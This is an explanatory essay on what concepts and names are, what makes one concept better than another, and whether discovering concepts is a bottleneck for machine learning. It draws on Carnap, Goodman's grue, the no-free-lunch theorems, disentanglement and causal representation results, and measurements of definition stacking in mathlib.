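# Why naming and abstraction are hard, and whether finding the right concepts limits machine learning

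## What are concepts, abstractions and names, and what makes one good?

A concept is a way of grouping cases that a person or a machine can apply to new cases and reason with. Philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and computer scientists all study how concepts arise, and a recurring complaint among them is that good ones are hard to find, define and name. Some researchers argue that finding the right concepts is a bottleneck in machine learning, where programs improve by adjusting themselves to data rather than by following rules a programmer wrote. On this view, more data and faster chips help little until someone supplies the ideas. How far this is true depends partly on what a concept is and what makes one better than another.

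A child who has seen goldfish and trout and then calls a carp a fish has applied the concept of a fish to a new case. The concept is also an abstraction, a description that drops some details (colour, size, which pond) and keeps those that matter for a range of purposes. "Abstraction" can also mean the act of making such a description. Gregory Murphy, a psychologist who studies categories, remarks in The MIT Press Reader's *How We Sort the World* that every category simplifies and so throws information away. The loss is harmless only while nobody needs the missing details. A name is the word or symbol people use to recall a concept, reuse it and pass it to others. A definition states what falls under the concept. Definitions are exact in mathematics and usually approximate elsewhere. For example, "an animal that lives in water and swims with fins" fits trout, but it also fits whales, which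 are not fish.

A representation is the internal form in which a learning system encodes its inputs, whether or not people have words for what it encodes. Programs that learn from text, for example, often give each word a position in a space of a few hundred dimensions, with "trout" close to "salmon". *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) points out that the program constructs these dimensions during training and that they usually have no specific meaning. People have similar encodings. English speakers hear "r" and "l" as different sounds, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does not count this as having a concept of either sound, because they may not be able to use the encoding in deliberate thought. When comparing people with machines, it is more practical to use a looser test and check whether the system can apply a grouping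 to new cases and draw inferences from it.

### Noticing, stating and naming

In ordinary speech, to "name" something can mean noticing a useful distinction, stating it exactly, or choosing a word for it. Whales illustrate the difference between these tasks. A sailor who cuts one open and finds lungs and warm blood has noticed a difference between whales and cod. Stating that difference exactly is harder, because lungfish also breathe air and some tuna keep their muscles warmer than the sea. Choosing a word is a separate decision. English speakers could have kept "fish" for everything that swims and coined a new term for the narrower group, but most of them narrowed the meaning of "fish" instead.

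People can succeed at one task without succeeding at the others. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people seem to have concepts they have no word for. People also use words such as "knowledge" confidently without agreeing on a definition.

*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2025) retells a case from mathematics in which the tasks are easy to tell apart. The city of Königsberg had seven bridges joining four pieces of land, and people looked for a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Each failed attempt ruled out only one route. Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker who enters a piece of land must also leave it, so any piece where the walk neither starts nor ends needs an even number of bridges. This leads to an exact statement: if more than two pieces of land have an odd number of bridges, no such walk exists. In Königsberg all four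 did, with five bridges at one and three at each of the others. Mathematicians now call a piece of land a "vertex" and its number of bridges the vertex's "degree", but the proof would work with any other names.

Labels also matter because they let other people pick up a concept and combine it with their own. Asvin G. calls a concept implicit when it only changes which available moves a solver tries first, like a chess player's feeling that a position looks dangerous. An explicit concept adds a new move, as counting the odd pieces of land did, and other people can use it too. Chemists before Dmitri Mendeleev knew about atomic weight and knew that some elements behave alike. Mendeleev arranged the elements by both, found gaps in the table, and predicted the weight, density and chemical behaviour of a missing element. When chemists discovered gallium in 1875, its properties matched his predictions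 almost exactly. People cannot combine a hunch in one person's head, or a pattern in one network, with other concepts in this way until someone finds a way to state it.

### Accounts of what a concept is

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main options: a representation in the mind, an ability (such as telling cats from non-cats), or an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word. Philosophers also disagree about how concepts are built, and that dispute matters more for machine learning.

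On the classical account, a concept is a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A bachelor, for example, is an unmarried man. The account is appealing because the same conditions explain how people learn the concept, how they sort things under it and what it refers to. But philosophers have produced very few definitions of everyday concepts that other philosophers accept. The account also fails to explain some well-established findings about sorting. As Otsuka notes, people are slower and less reliable at classifying an eel as a fish than a trout, although an eel meets any sensible definition just as fully. Otsuka also cites the philosopher Hermann Lotze's older objection that if forming a concept only means dropping differences, then cherries and raw meat yield the useless concept of red juicy food.

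Prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, replaces the list of conditions with similarity. An animal counts as a fish if it shares enough of the features that fish typically have. This would explain the slow response to eels, which share fewer of those features. But the prototype of a combined concept can't always be derived from the prototypes of its parts. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, although they don't expect this of a typical pet or a typical fish. People also don't always rely on similarity when they stop to think. If surgeons alter a dog until it looks like a raccoon, most adults and even children say that it is still a dog.

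The raccoon case is the best evidence for what psychologists call the "theory theory", which holds that a concept gets its content from its role in a body of beliefs about how the world works, much as "mass" gets its content from physics. Someone who knows a little biology classifies a whale by its lungs and milk rather than its shape. But people have different beliefs, and if every belief about fish helps determine the concept, a marine biologist and a four-year-old don't share one. It is then unclear how they can talk to each other about fish.

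Many researchers now accept that all these structures play a part. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "concept" for the mental item that refers to, say, fish, and "conceptions" for the definitions, examples, typical features and theories that a person stores with it. This matters for judging machines, because sorting photographs of animals correctly shows that a program has something like a prototype, but not whether it would also get the altered dog right, and for the right reason.

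### Carnap's tests for a replacement concept

None of these accounts explains what makes one concept better than another. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap took up that problem in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where he described explication, the procedure of replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that is more useful in some theory. According to *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015), the investigator first clarifies the old concept informally, by listing clear cases and separating different senses of the word, and then introduces the new concept with explicit rules for its use. One of Carnap's examples is the concept of fish. The everyday concept is adequate for selling fish, but for biology Carnap replaces it with *piscis*, which Brun simplifies to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate".

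Carnap judged a replacement by four tests, and a concept can pass each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Similarity.** People must be able to use the new concept in place of the old one in the contexts that matter. Differences are allowable, even over cases that once seemed clear: *piscis* keeps the trout and drops the whale.
- **Exactness.** The rules for the new concept must leave less room for doubt. "Cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate" does better than "swimming creature", though read literally it admits sea snakes.
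- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept should allow investigators to state many general laws, or in mathematics many theorems.
- **Simplicity.** Among candidates that do well on the other tests, the one with the simpler rules and simpler laws wins.

The definition of "planet" that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2006 is a small example of how the tests apply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats it as a largely unproblematic case. A planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto lost its status but the other eight familiar planets kept theirs, so the new concept is only modestly less similar to the old one, and it is clearly more exact. Other replacements change a concept much more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement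 to its entry on Carnap, scientific concepts have often developed from a yes-or-no form ("warm") through a comparison ("warmer than") to a number ("25 degrees centigrade").

Fruitfulness matters most here, and it is the hardest of the four criteria to measure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap never explained how to count the laws a concept helps state, even though anyone can turn one law into endlessly many by trivial rewording. Fruitfulness also tends to become clear only after people have worked with a concept for a while, so it gives little guidance to a person or machine choosing among candidates.

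Asvin G. gives a more detailed list of the marks of a good concept, all of them ways to get more information from the same search effort. One is that a single step can reveal a lot. Suppose someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and wonders whether dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying arrangements could take almost for ever. But each domino covers one dark and one light square, and the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so dominoes cannot cover the board. The other marks are that a concept applies to a whole family of problems, splits a hard problem into parts that people can check separately, opens questions nobody could have posed before, and links distant fields. An example of the last is Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of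 a network drawn on a sphere. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. On a ring-shaped surface the same sum is 0. Counting corners, edges and faces therefore reveals the shape of the surface, which is valuable for reasons that have little to do with similarity to an older idea.

Carnap did not expect a concept to have a single correct replacement, since different purposes can call for different ones. Peter Strawson, an Oxford ordinary-language philosopher, objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many problems arise from loose wording and disappear once the wording is exact. Both have a point about replacing "fish" with *Piscis*, which clears up confusion for someone asking how whales breathe but doesn't help someone asking what a whaling crew in 1800 meant by "fish".

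### Divisions in nature or tools for a purpose

The disagreement about Carnap's method is part of a more basic one about whether good concepts follow divisions that exist in nature or divisions that people draw to suit what they are doing.

John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, takes a position close to the second view in The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*. He doubts that anything could show the everyday exclusion of whales to be wrong, but he also accepts the older usage. On his account, whales were fish when people classed them as fish, and they are not fish now that almost all educated people are confident they are not. Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, is blunter. In remarks quoted in Zack M. Davis's *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, he argues that "fish" naturally means swimming creatures, including dolphins, and that a child who points at a whale and says "fish" has made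 no mistake.

Davis replies in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021) with an argument from prediction. Someone who learns only that dolphins are grouped with salmon and sharks will correctly predict their outline and fins, but someone who learns that they are grouped with monkeys, squirrels and horses will correctly predict lungs, warm blood, milk, skeletal structure and much of the genome. The mammal grouping assigns a higher probability to more of what people observe about dolphins, and deciding to use words differently cannot change that.

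The argument from ancestry is strong, but it does not single out one grouping. A letter to the journal *Inference* describes evolutionary biologists who want "fish" to stand for a complete branch of the family tree, the jawed vertebrates, which includes whales and people. Biologists who apply ancestry strictly in this way count whales as fish, even though ancestry had seemed to be a reason to exclude them. *Piscis*, by contrast, does not correspond to any complete branch.

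A person's purposes, then, seem to determine which features they want to predict, and the world determines which grouping predicts them well. If concepts depend mostly on the world, a program with enough data might arrive at human concepts unaided. Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, conjectures that a wide range of minds would converge on roughly the same concepts. To the extent that concepts depend on purposes, the program also needs to know what people want the concepts for.

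### Three strengths of the bottleneck claim

Early AI researchers met a version of the bottleneck in the last century when they built expert systems, programs that applied rules to a store of specialist knowledge. Someone had to decide which objects and attributes the store should contain, and getting this from human experts was so laborious that, as Otsuka recalls, the field called the obstacle "Feigenbaum's bottleneck", after the expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum. Modern systems learn their representations from data, so the claim that finding the right concepts limits machine learning has changed. People now make it in at least three strengths, and evidence for one often doesn't support the next.

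The weak form of the claim is that finding good concepts takes any learner, human or machine, a lot of time and resources. This could be true even if machines find them far faster than people do, and it is no reason to think that machines need human help.

The middle form holds that present systems mostly work with inherited concepts, those taken from human text, labels or design, and form few independently. Asvin G. defends a view close to this. Over millions of training games, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, changed how it rated possible moves, but its way of rating them stayed fixed during any one game. Asvin G. argues that language models likewise keep their concepts fixed during a single episode of reasoning, and that they lack Euler's step, the creation of a new concept in the middle of a problem. Asvin G. does not regard the gap as permanent and sketches research that might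 close it, such as programs that look for structures recurring across many proofs and turn them into definitions. The middle form is much more plausible if only explicit concepts count, since machines form plenty of concepts if AlphaGo's unnamed patterns are included.

The strong form holds that present systems cannot form new concepts at all. One clear counterexample would refute it, while the middle form could survive a handful. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, comes close to the strong form in *LLMs can't jump*, which concerns large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. He separates deduction (deriving consequences from premises) and induction (generalising from many cases) from abduction (inventing a hypothesis to explain something puzzling). He considers language models good at the first two and "structurally incapable" of the last. His example is Einstein's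 general relativity. Before Einstein, experiments had confirmed the equality of inertial and gravitational mass to about one part in a billion, and the one known anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, could readily be explained by an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, so nothing would have driven it to a new theory of space and time.

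Zahavy makes a good argument against the idea that discovery is only the compression of data, but it is less convincing as proof that language models can't make discoveries like Einstein's. He grants that a language model might spot the conflict between Newton's gravity and the physics of fields, which prompted Einstein's work, and that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest. The model would still have to choose those assumptions, and a single historical case cannot establish that no amount of training on text would teach it to do so. His proposed remedy is another kind of model, one that simulates the physical world consistently, so the limit he describes applies to language models and not to machine learning in general.

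## Why can't the data alone say which concepts to use?

A program that started with no preferences among concepts would have too many to choose from. Suppose it describes each animal by n yes-or-no attributes, such as having fins or having lungs. The answers can combine in 2^n ways, and a concept may include or exclude each combination, so there are 2^(2^n) possible concepts. With four attributes, there are 16 combinations and 65,536 concepts. A fifth attribute raises the number of concepts to about 4.3 billion.

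Labeling 10 of the 16 kinds as fish or not fish eliminates all but 64 of the 65,536 concepts. But for each of the other six kinds, 32 of the remaining concepts include it and 32 exclude it, so the program has learned nothing about whether it is a fish. Even after 15 kinds are labeled, two concepts still fit, and one includes the last kind while the other excludes it.

One remedy, described in Yudkowsky's *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), is to consider only rules in which each attribute must be "yes", must be "no", or doesn't matter. Forty attributes then allow about 12 quintillion rules instead of 2^(2^40), and 64 examples can be enough to find the right one, provided that each example eliminates about half of the remaining rules. A program that considered every concept would need all trillion or so possible cases as examples. But rules of this form cannot express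 "sunny or warm", so if that is the right concept for good tennis days, as in Yudkowsky's example, the program will never find it.

The restriction is an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", because the restriction excludes far more concepts than the examples do.

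### The ugly duckling theorem

People normally break such ties by similarity, treating an unfamiliar animal like the known animals it most resembles. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that this works only if some properties count for more than others.

Eight classes can be formed from a trout, a carp and a whale: the empty class, three classes with one animal, three with two, and one with all three. Suppose we measure how similar two animals are by counting the classes that contain both. Every pair is then equally similar, because each shares exactly two classes, the class of just that pair and the class of all three. The same holds for n objects, where every pair shares 2^(n−2) classes. Watanabe called this result the "ugly duckling theorem" because it makes a duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

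Of the three animals, only the trout and the whale have English names with five letters, so the class {trout, whale} reflects a real property even if it looks contrived. Most people would dismiss spelling as irrelevant to zoology, but that gives gills more weight than spelling, and nothing in the list of classes justifies the weights. Even Davis, who argues that "mammal" predicts more about dolphins than "fish" does, relies on a prior list of features worth predicting.

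### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a similar difficulty in extending past patterns to the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives his full argument, which is roughly as follows.

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far has been green.
2. Pick a future date, say the start of 2040. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before then and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue.
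3. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green.
4. If a run of instances supports a generalisation, the record supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as it supports "all emeralds are green".
5. But an emerald that someone first examines in 2041 will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. The same evidence supports two incompatible predictions.

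No emerald has to change colour for this to work. The two hypotheses disagree only about stones that nobody has looked at yet.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words are basic. He defined a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before 2040 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2040, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so the form of a definition can't show which words are safe to use in predictions.

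### Entrenchment and natural properties

Goodman's own solution was to look at how people have used the words. English speakers have extended "green" to new cases many times and have almost never done so with "grue". He called "green" better entrenched, and when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, he preferred the one with better entrenched terms. This is a fair description of what people do, and it suggests why a program trained on human text would favour "green", since the text records people's choices. But entrenchment is a poor guide to new concepts, which have no record of use. Goodman let a new term inherit entrenchment from an older one, which probably helps more with a refinement like *piscis* than with a concept that breaks with earlier thinking.

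Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, looked for the difference in the world instead. He counts any class of things, however miscellaneous, as a property, so any two things share infinitely many properties. Such properties "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". He therefore singles out a small minority as natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties help determine what things can cause. Electric charge is a good candidate for a natural property, unlike grue. Lewis used the distinction to explain laws of nature, causation and what people's thoughts are about, among other things, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* describes a way to extend it to prediction. On this view, it is rational to project a suitable natural property onto new cases without prior evidence that this is safe,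 as long as nothing suggests otherwise.

Pruss (2021), in *Naturalness and induction*, objects that "green" is not very natural either. Roughly, a green object reflects or emits light with a strong peak near 540 nanometres, but a full definition also has to specify normal conditions, because a red LED, for example, can look white when it is off. Lewis could answer that naturalness comes in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, he seems to have thought that the more simply a property can be defined in terms of perfectly natural ones, the more natural it is, though whether this works is an open question. "Green" would still be more natural than "grue" if the simplest definition of "grue" has to include the definitions of "green" and "blue" as well as a date. But Lewis leaves it to physics to discover which properties are perfectly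 natural, so in practice a learner who is still searching for good concepts has no list of these properties to consult.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which appear to show that all learning methods are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways to label them tasty or not. Someone tastes six kinds, and a program has to predict the other two. Four of the 256 labellings fit the results. Whatever the program predicts, it gets both bowls right under one of these labellings, both wrong under another, and one right under each of the remaining two. Its average error across the four labellings is one half, and a program that predicted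 the opposite would do equally well.

Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". The average gives every labelling the same weight, which amounts to assuming that the bowls someone has tasted carry no information about the others. No learning method would work in such a world. Wolpert claimed that nobody can prove one algorithm better than another without assumptions about the world, but he denied that algorithms are equally good in practice.

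A weaker result holds without the equal weights: any fixed rule that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another rule does well, so no such rule is best everywhere. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods also take a set of candidate hypotheses as input. For suitable sets, theorists can prove that a method does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the set. These proofs justify choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training examples rather than the one with the most, but they do not justify the set itself. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise argues that a method can be justified relative to a set of hypotheses, but that no set has an absolute justification.

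### A preference for short descriptions

A preference for hypotheses with short descriptions is one bias that might suit many subjects. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) contrasts this preference with the equal weighting behind Wolpert's result. The usual measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Equal weighting puts nearly all the weight on disordered strings, because at most one bit string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. A labelling picked at random therefore almost certainly contains no pattern worth finding.

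Real data are more regular than random data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained neural networks to compress the labels in ordinary datasets into far less space than random labels would need. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, as pictures and gave them to networks designed for images. The networks' bias toward simple patterns helped there too. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned much higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, and even untrained networks with random weights gave such sequences higher probability.

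This is good evidence that engineers don't need to design a new bias for every task, but weaker evidence that a machine could find concepts from scratch. People had already chosen the columns of the tables and the categories for the pictures, so some of the regularity the networks exploited may have come from human concepts. A preference for short descriptions also doesn't fully escape Goodman's symmetry, because length depends on the language. In a language with basic words for grue and bleen, "all emeralds are grue" is the shorter hypothesis.

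### Separating factors without labels

A program that learns from raw, unlabelled data has to find its own variables. Suppose it is given thousands of pictures of one shape that differ only in the shape's position and size. Researchers would like it to encode each picture as two numbers, one for position and one for size. They call such an encoding "disentangled".

Let p be the position and s the size, each measured from its average in suitable units, and suppose they vary independently and follow the same bell curve. On a graph of s against p, the pictures form a round cloud, because the density at any point depends only on p² + s², its squared distance from the centre. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which gives two new numbers:

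u = (p + s)/√2 and v = (s − p)/√2.

Since u² + v² = p² + s², the cloud has the same shape on the new axes, and u and v are again independent and follow the same bell curve. A program that uses u and v can therefore reproduce every picture with the right frequency, even though moving the shape without resizing it changes both u and v. The pictures give no reason to prefer p and s to u and v, or to axes at any other angle. As with green and grue, each pair looks like a mixture when described in terms of the other, since u combines position and size, and p = (u − v)/√2 combines u and v.

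The same problem arises with distributions other than bell curves. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that whenever two or more continuous factors vary independently, there are infinitely many ways to scramble them so that every new number depends on every old one but the overall distribution stays the same. For example, if the values fill a square evenly, one can stretch each axis until its values follow a bell curve, rotate, and then undo the stretching. The stretching is needed because rotation alone would move the square's corners.

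Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images, with 50 random starting points for each setting. The random start and the tuning seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. They didn't find that disentangled encodings reduced the number of examples a program needs for later tasks. They say the theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, since real images may have structure that a well-chosen bias can exploit.

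### What interventions add

Pictures from a changed situation can settle the choice between p, s and u, v, though more pictures of the same sort would not. Suppose that in a second batch sizes spread twice as widely, so that their variance is 4 instead of 1, while positions vary as before. The cloud is now an ellipse stretched along the size axis. Position and size are still independent, but u and v now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 instead of 0. Only rotations that line up with position and size keep the two numbers independent in both batches.

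Research on causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden causes and the relations between them from raw data, extends this idea to variables that influence each other. In the main results of *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023), the hidden variables can produce the observations in any smooth and reversible way. A single dataset is not enough to recover them. For two hidden variables, three datasets are enough, apart from certain coincidences: one collected without any intervention, and one for each variable, collected after an intervention cuts that variable off from its usual causes. For more than two variables, the proof uses two different interventions on each. The program must be given the number of variables, but not which one each intervention changed. It can't determine the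 variables' order or scale, so it might recover size, but in unfamiliar units and without a name.

In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) proved that one intervention per hidden variable is enough to identify the variables if they follow bell curves and influence each other linearly. However, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of the field, noted that practical models were still lacking.

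Clean interventions are also rare outside the laboratory and sometimes within it. Genetic techniques such as RNA interference often change how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, proved that a program can recover the complete network of causes from such partial changes, even if several variables change at once and nobody knows which. This requires more varied data and stronger assumptions about how the variables behave. For two hidden variables, one of which causes the other, the proof assumes eight sufficiently different environments, whereas von Kügelgen and colleagues needed three. Each recovered variable may also be mixed with some of its causes. Ng and colleagues tested the theory only on simulated data.

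All of this work assumes that there is a correct set of variables to recover. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that the choice can be arbitrary, because another representation may qualify equally well as the causal one. If the pictures came from a machine with one dial that changed u and another that changed v, u and v would be the sensible variables to look for. The concepts that the data support therefore depend partly on what people, or nature, happen to vary.

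A learner needs an inductive bias, but it can still discover concepts without a person supplying them. Restricting rules to a simple form, preferring short descriptions and assuming that changes affect few things at a time all narrow the choice without listing any concepts in advance. People need a bias as well, since grue and the ugly duckling theorem are as much a problem for them as for machines, and they still arrived at "green" and "fish". The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that natural selection gave people theirs, because a sense of similarity that led to good predictions helped their ancestors survive. That may explain why two green emeralds look alike, but it probably doesn't explain why biologists class whales with squirrels, since that grouping is unlikely to have helped anyone's ancestors survive. So people must also be able to revise their sense of similarity as they study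 a subject, and a machine needs some way to do the same if it is to find concepts in an unfamiliar field.

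## How much does a good definition save?

The fruitfulness of a concept is hard to measure, but it is easy to count the symbols it saves. Someone who writes numbers as strokes needs 999 strokes for 999. With one extra sign for ten and another for a hundred, the same number takes 27 symbols: nine hundreds, nine tens and nine strokes. The new signs express nothing that strokes could not, but they save more the higher one counts. Each further sign, worth ten times the last, multiplies the range by ten and adds only nine symbols to the longest number, so 999,999 takes 54. (Modern notation gets 999 down to three symbols by adding signs for two to nine and letting position do the work of the signs for ten and a hundred.)

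### When a definition pays for itself

New signs have a cost, because someone has to define them. A fair count of the total length is therefore

L(D) + L(X | D),

where L(D) is the length of the definitions and L(X | D) is the length of the material X when written with their help. Statisticians who follow the "minimum description length" principle choose the definitions that make this sum smallest.

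The sentence "*Piscis* means cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate" defines Carnap's *piscis* in five words, and each later use of the name takes one word instead of three. The definition lengthens a text that uses the concept once from three words to six, and one that uses it twice from six to seven. With three uses, it shortens the text from nine words to eight. In general, defining a one-word name for a phrase of m words shortens a text once the number of uses exceeds (m + 2)/(m − 1). A two-word phrase must come up at least five times, but two uses are enough for any phrase of five words or more.

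This count treats all names as equally short, which is accurate only for small vocabularies. Telling a thousand names apart takes about 10 bits per name, and telling a million apart takes about 20. Adding rarely used definitions therefore makes the names of useful ones slightly longer.

Definitions save the most when they build on each other. Defining a sign for a million directly would take a million strokes. But if each sign stands for ten copies of the one before, the six signs from ten to a million take 12 symbols each to define, counting the new sign and an equals sign, or 72 in all.

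Expanding a stack of definitions into basic signs shows how much length it saves. Nicolas Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of French mathematicians, built mathematics up from a few basic signs and defined the number 1 in terms of them. In *The ineffable name of 1*, Mathias (1999) reported that this definition has 4,523,659,424,929 symbols when written out in full. That count treats the ordered pair as a basic sign. When Solovay (1998) instead used a common definition of the ordered pair in terms of sets, the length rose to about 2.4 × 10^54. This one extra definition near the bottom of the stack multiplied the expanded length by about 5 × 10^41 because everything above it used ordered pairs repeatedly.

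### Bags and strings

In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) asked how much definitions extend what people can write. Suppose a writer may use at most s symbols. The reach of the definitions is the largest length r such that the writer can express everything whose full expansion has length r or less. With strokes alone, the reach is s. With signs for all the powers of ten, it grows exponentially, roughly as 10^(s/9).

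Other sets of signs strike a different balance between the number of definitions and the length of what people write with them. For numbers up to a million:

| Signs besides the single stroke | New signs needed | Most symbols any number needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Powers of ten | 6 | 54 |
| Square numbers | 999 | 4 |

The last row follows from Joseph-Louis Lagrange's theorem that every whole number is the sum of at most four squares. With a sign for each square, a writer could write any whole number using at most four signs, but would have to learn a thousand different signs to reach a million. The powers of ten do almost as well with six signs.

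All this works because the order of the strokes doesn't matter. Order doesn't matter in a bag of apples and pears either, so two numbers describe it completely, and there are only 5,151 different bags of up to 100 pieces. If the fruit lies in a row and the order counts, there are 2^100 possible rows of 100 pieces, or about 1.27 × 10^30. With a dictionary of a million entries, five entries in a row can be chosen in only 10^30 ways, so some rows of 100 need at least six entries. By the same count, some rows of 1,000 need at least 51. A million definitions therefore shorten the worst cases by a factor of about 20, which doesn't improve as the rows get longer.

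Letting the dictionary grow with the length of the strings helps surprisingly little. Aksenov and colleagues proved that if the number of definitions for strings of length ℓ grows no faster than some fixed power of ℓ, the reach is still only proportional to s. With a two-letter alphabet and ℓ² definitions for each length ℓ (10,000 for strings of 100 letters), their formula puts the reach below 18s. They also constructed a dictionary that does much better, but it contains exponentially many strings of each length. Reach doesn't count the space the definitions take up, and this dictionary is far longer than the texts it shortens.

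The difference comes from how fast the number of possibilities grows, and order matters only because it usually speeds up that growth. Aksenov and colleagues show that sparse definitions also work in some systems where order matters but the rules make many arrangements equivalent. They work poorly for unconstrained strings, but a dictionary is useful for English because people write only a tiny fraction of the possible strings of letters.

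### Measurements from mathlib

Mathematicians find definitions useful in formal proofs, even though one might expect them to help little there, because proofs are strings in which order matters. Aksenov and colleagues propose that this is because people work in a thin part of the space of valid deductions, where the number of possibilities grows slowly, as it does for bags. They tested the idea on mathlib, the main library for Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. People wrote most of mathlib, and the October 2025 version that the team used contains more than 460,000 definitions, lemmas and theorems.

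For each item they measured its written length in Lean; its expanded length, after replacing every reference with what it refers to until only Lean's basic notions remain; and its depth, the longest chain of references down to those notions. Expanded lengths grow quickly. If an item refers twice to something of expanded length 50 and once to something of expanded length 30, its expanded length is 130, and each reference to it adds 130 to the expanded length of the item that refers to it.

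The median written length stays between about 50 and 120 symbols from the bottom of the library to the top, some 300 levels up, while the expanded length roughly doubles with each level. The longest expansion, of a result in algebraic geometry, has about 10^104 basic terms, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some very short items also have enormous expansions. For example, the statement and proof that zero is infinitesimal take up eight symbols in Lean and about 3.6 × 10^31 when expanded.

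These figures are good evidence that mathematicians stack their concepts many levels deep and keep each step short, but weaker evidence for the comparison with bags. Expanded length will double with each level of depth in any library where a typical item refers about twice to the level below. The team's record of references also leaves out their order, so it can't show directly whether order matters. The fit is also imperfect, because mathlib items with more written symbols tend to have longer expansions. If all the items were like the signs for powers of ten, written length would be unrelated to expanded length. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that mathlib mixes true building blocks with ordinary statements made from them, and they describe finding the building blocks as a deep open problem.

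Some of the expanded length also comes from Lean rather than from mathematics. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) explains that the references in a compiled proof include items Lean inserts automatically, for example to convert one type of number into another.

### Removing names and removing lemmas

Aksenov and colleagues got little compression when they counted only definition-like items as building blocks and left out the theorems. Avigad (2003) proved a related result about first-order logic, the standard system in which one can make claims about all objects but not about all sets of objects. In *Eliminating Definitions and Skolem Functions in First-Order Logic*, he showed that one can remove the definitions from a first-order proof with at most a polynomial increase in length, provided the theory is about at least two objects.

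This is compatible with the expansion of Bourbaki's number 1, because that figure comes from copying out every definition in full. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak 1998) describes how to avoid the copying. Suppose "D" abbreviates a page-long condition. Writing it out in "Ann is D and Bob is D" takes two pages, and if the condition itself contains defined terms that occur twice, the doubling continues. "Everyone who is either Ann or Bob is D" means the same thing and takes one page. The figure of 10^104 also comes from copying everything out, and a cleverer way of doing without the names might give a far smaller one.

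Lemmas are much harder to do without. A lemma is a statement that someone proves once and then uses as often as needed, usually with different values filled in. In formal logic, the step that uses a lemma is called a cut. It combines a proof of A with a proof of B that assumes A, and concludes B. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed how to turn any first-order proof into one without cuts. His procedure pushes each cut up towards the axioms and copies the lemma's proof wherever the argument relies on it. The copies may use other lemmas, whose proofs the procedure then has to copy too.

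Every formula in the resulting proof is part of the theorem, except that particular values may be filled in. A proof without cuts therefore can't use an idea that isn't already in the statement, such as Euler's count of the pieces of land with an odd number of bridges in a problem about walks.

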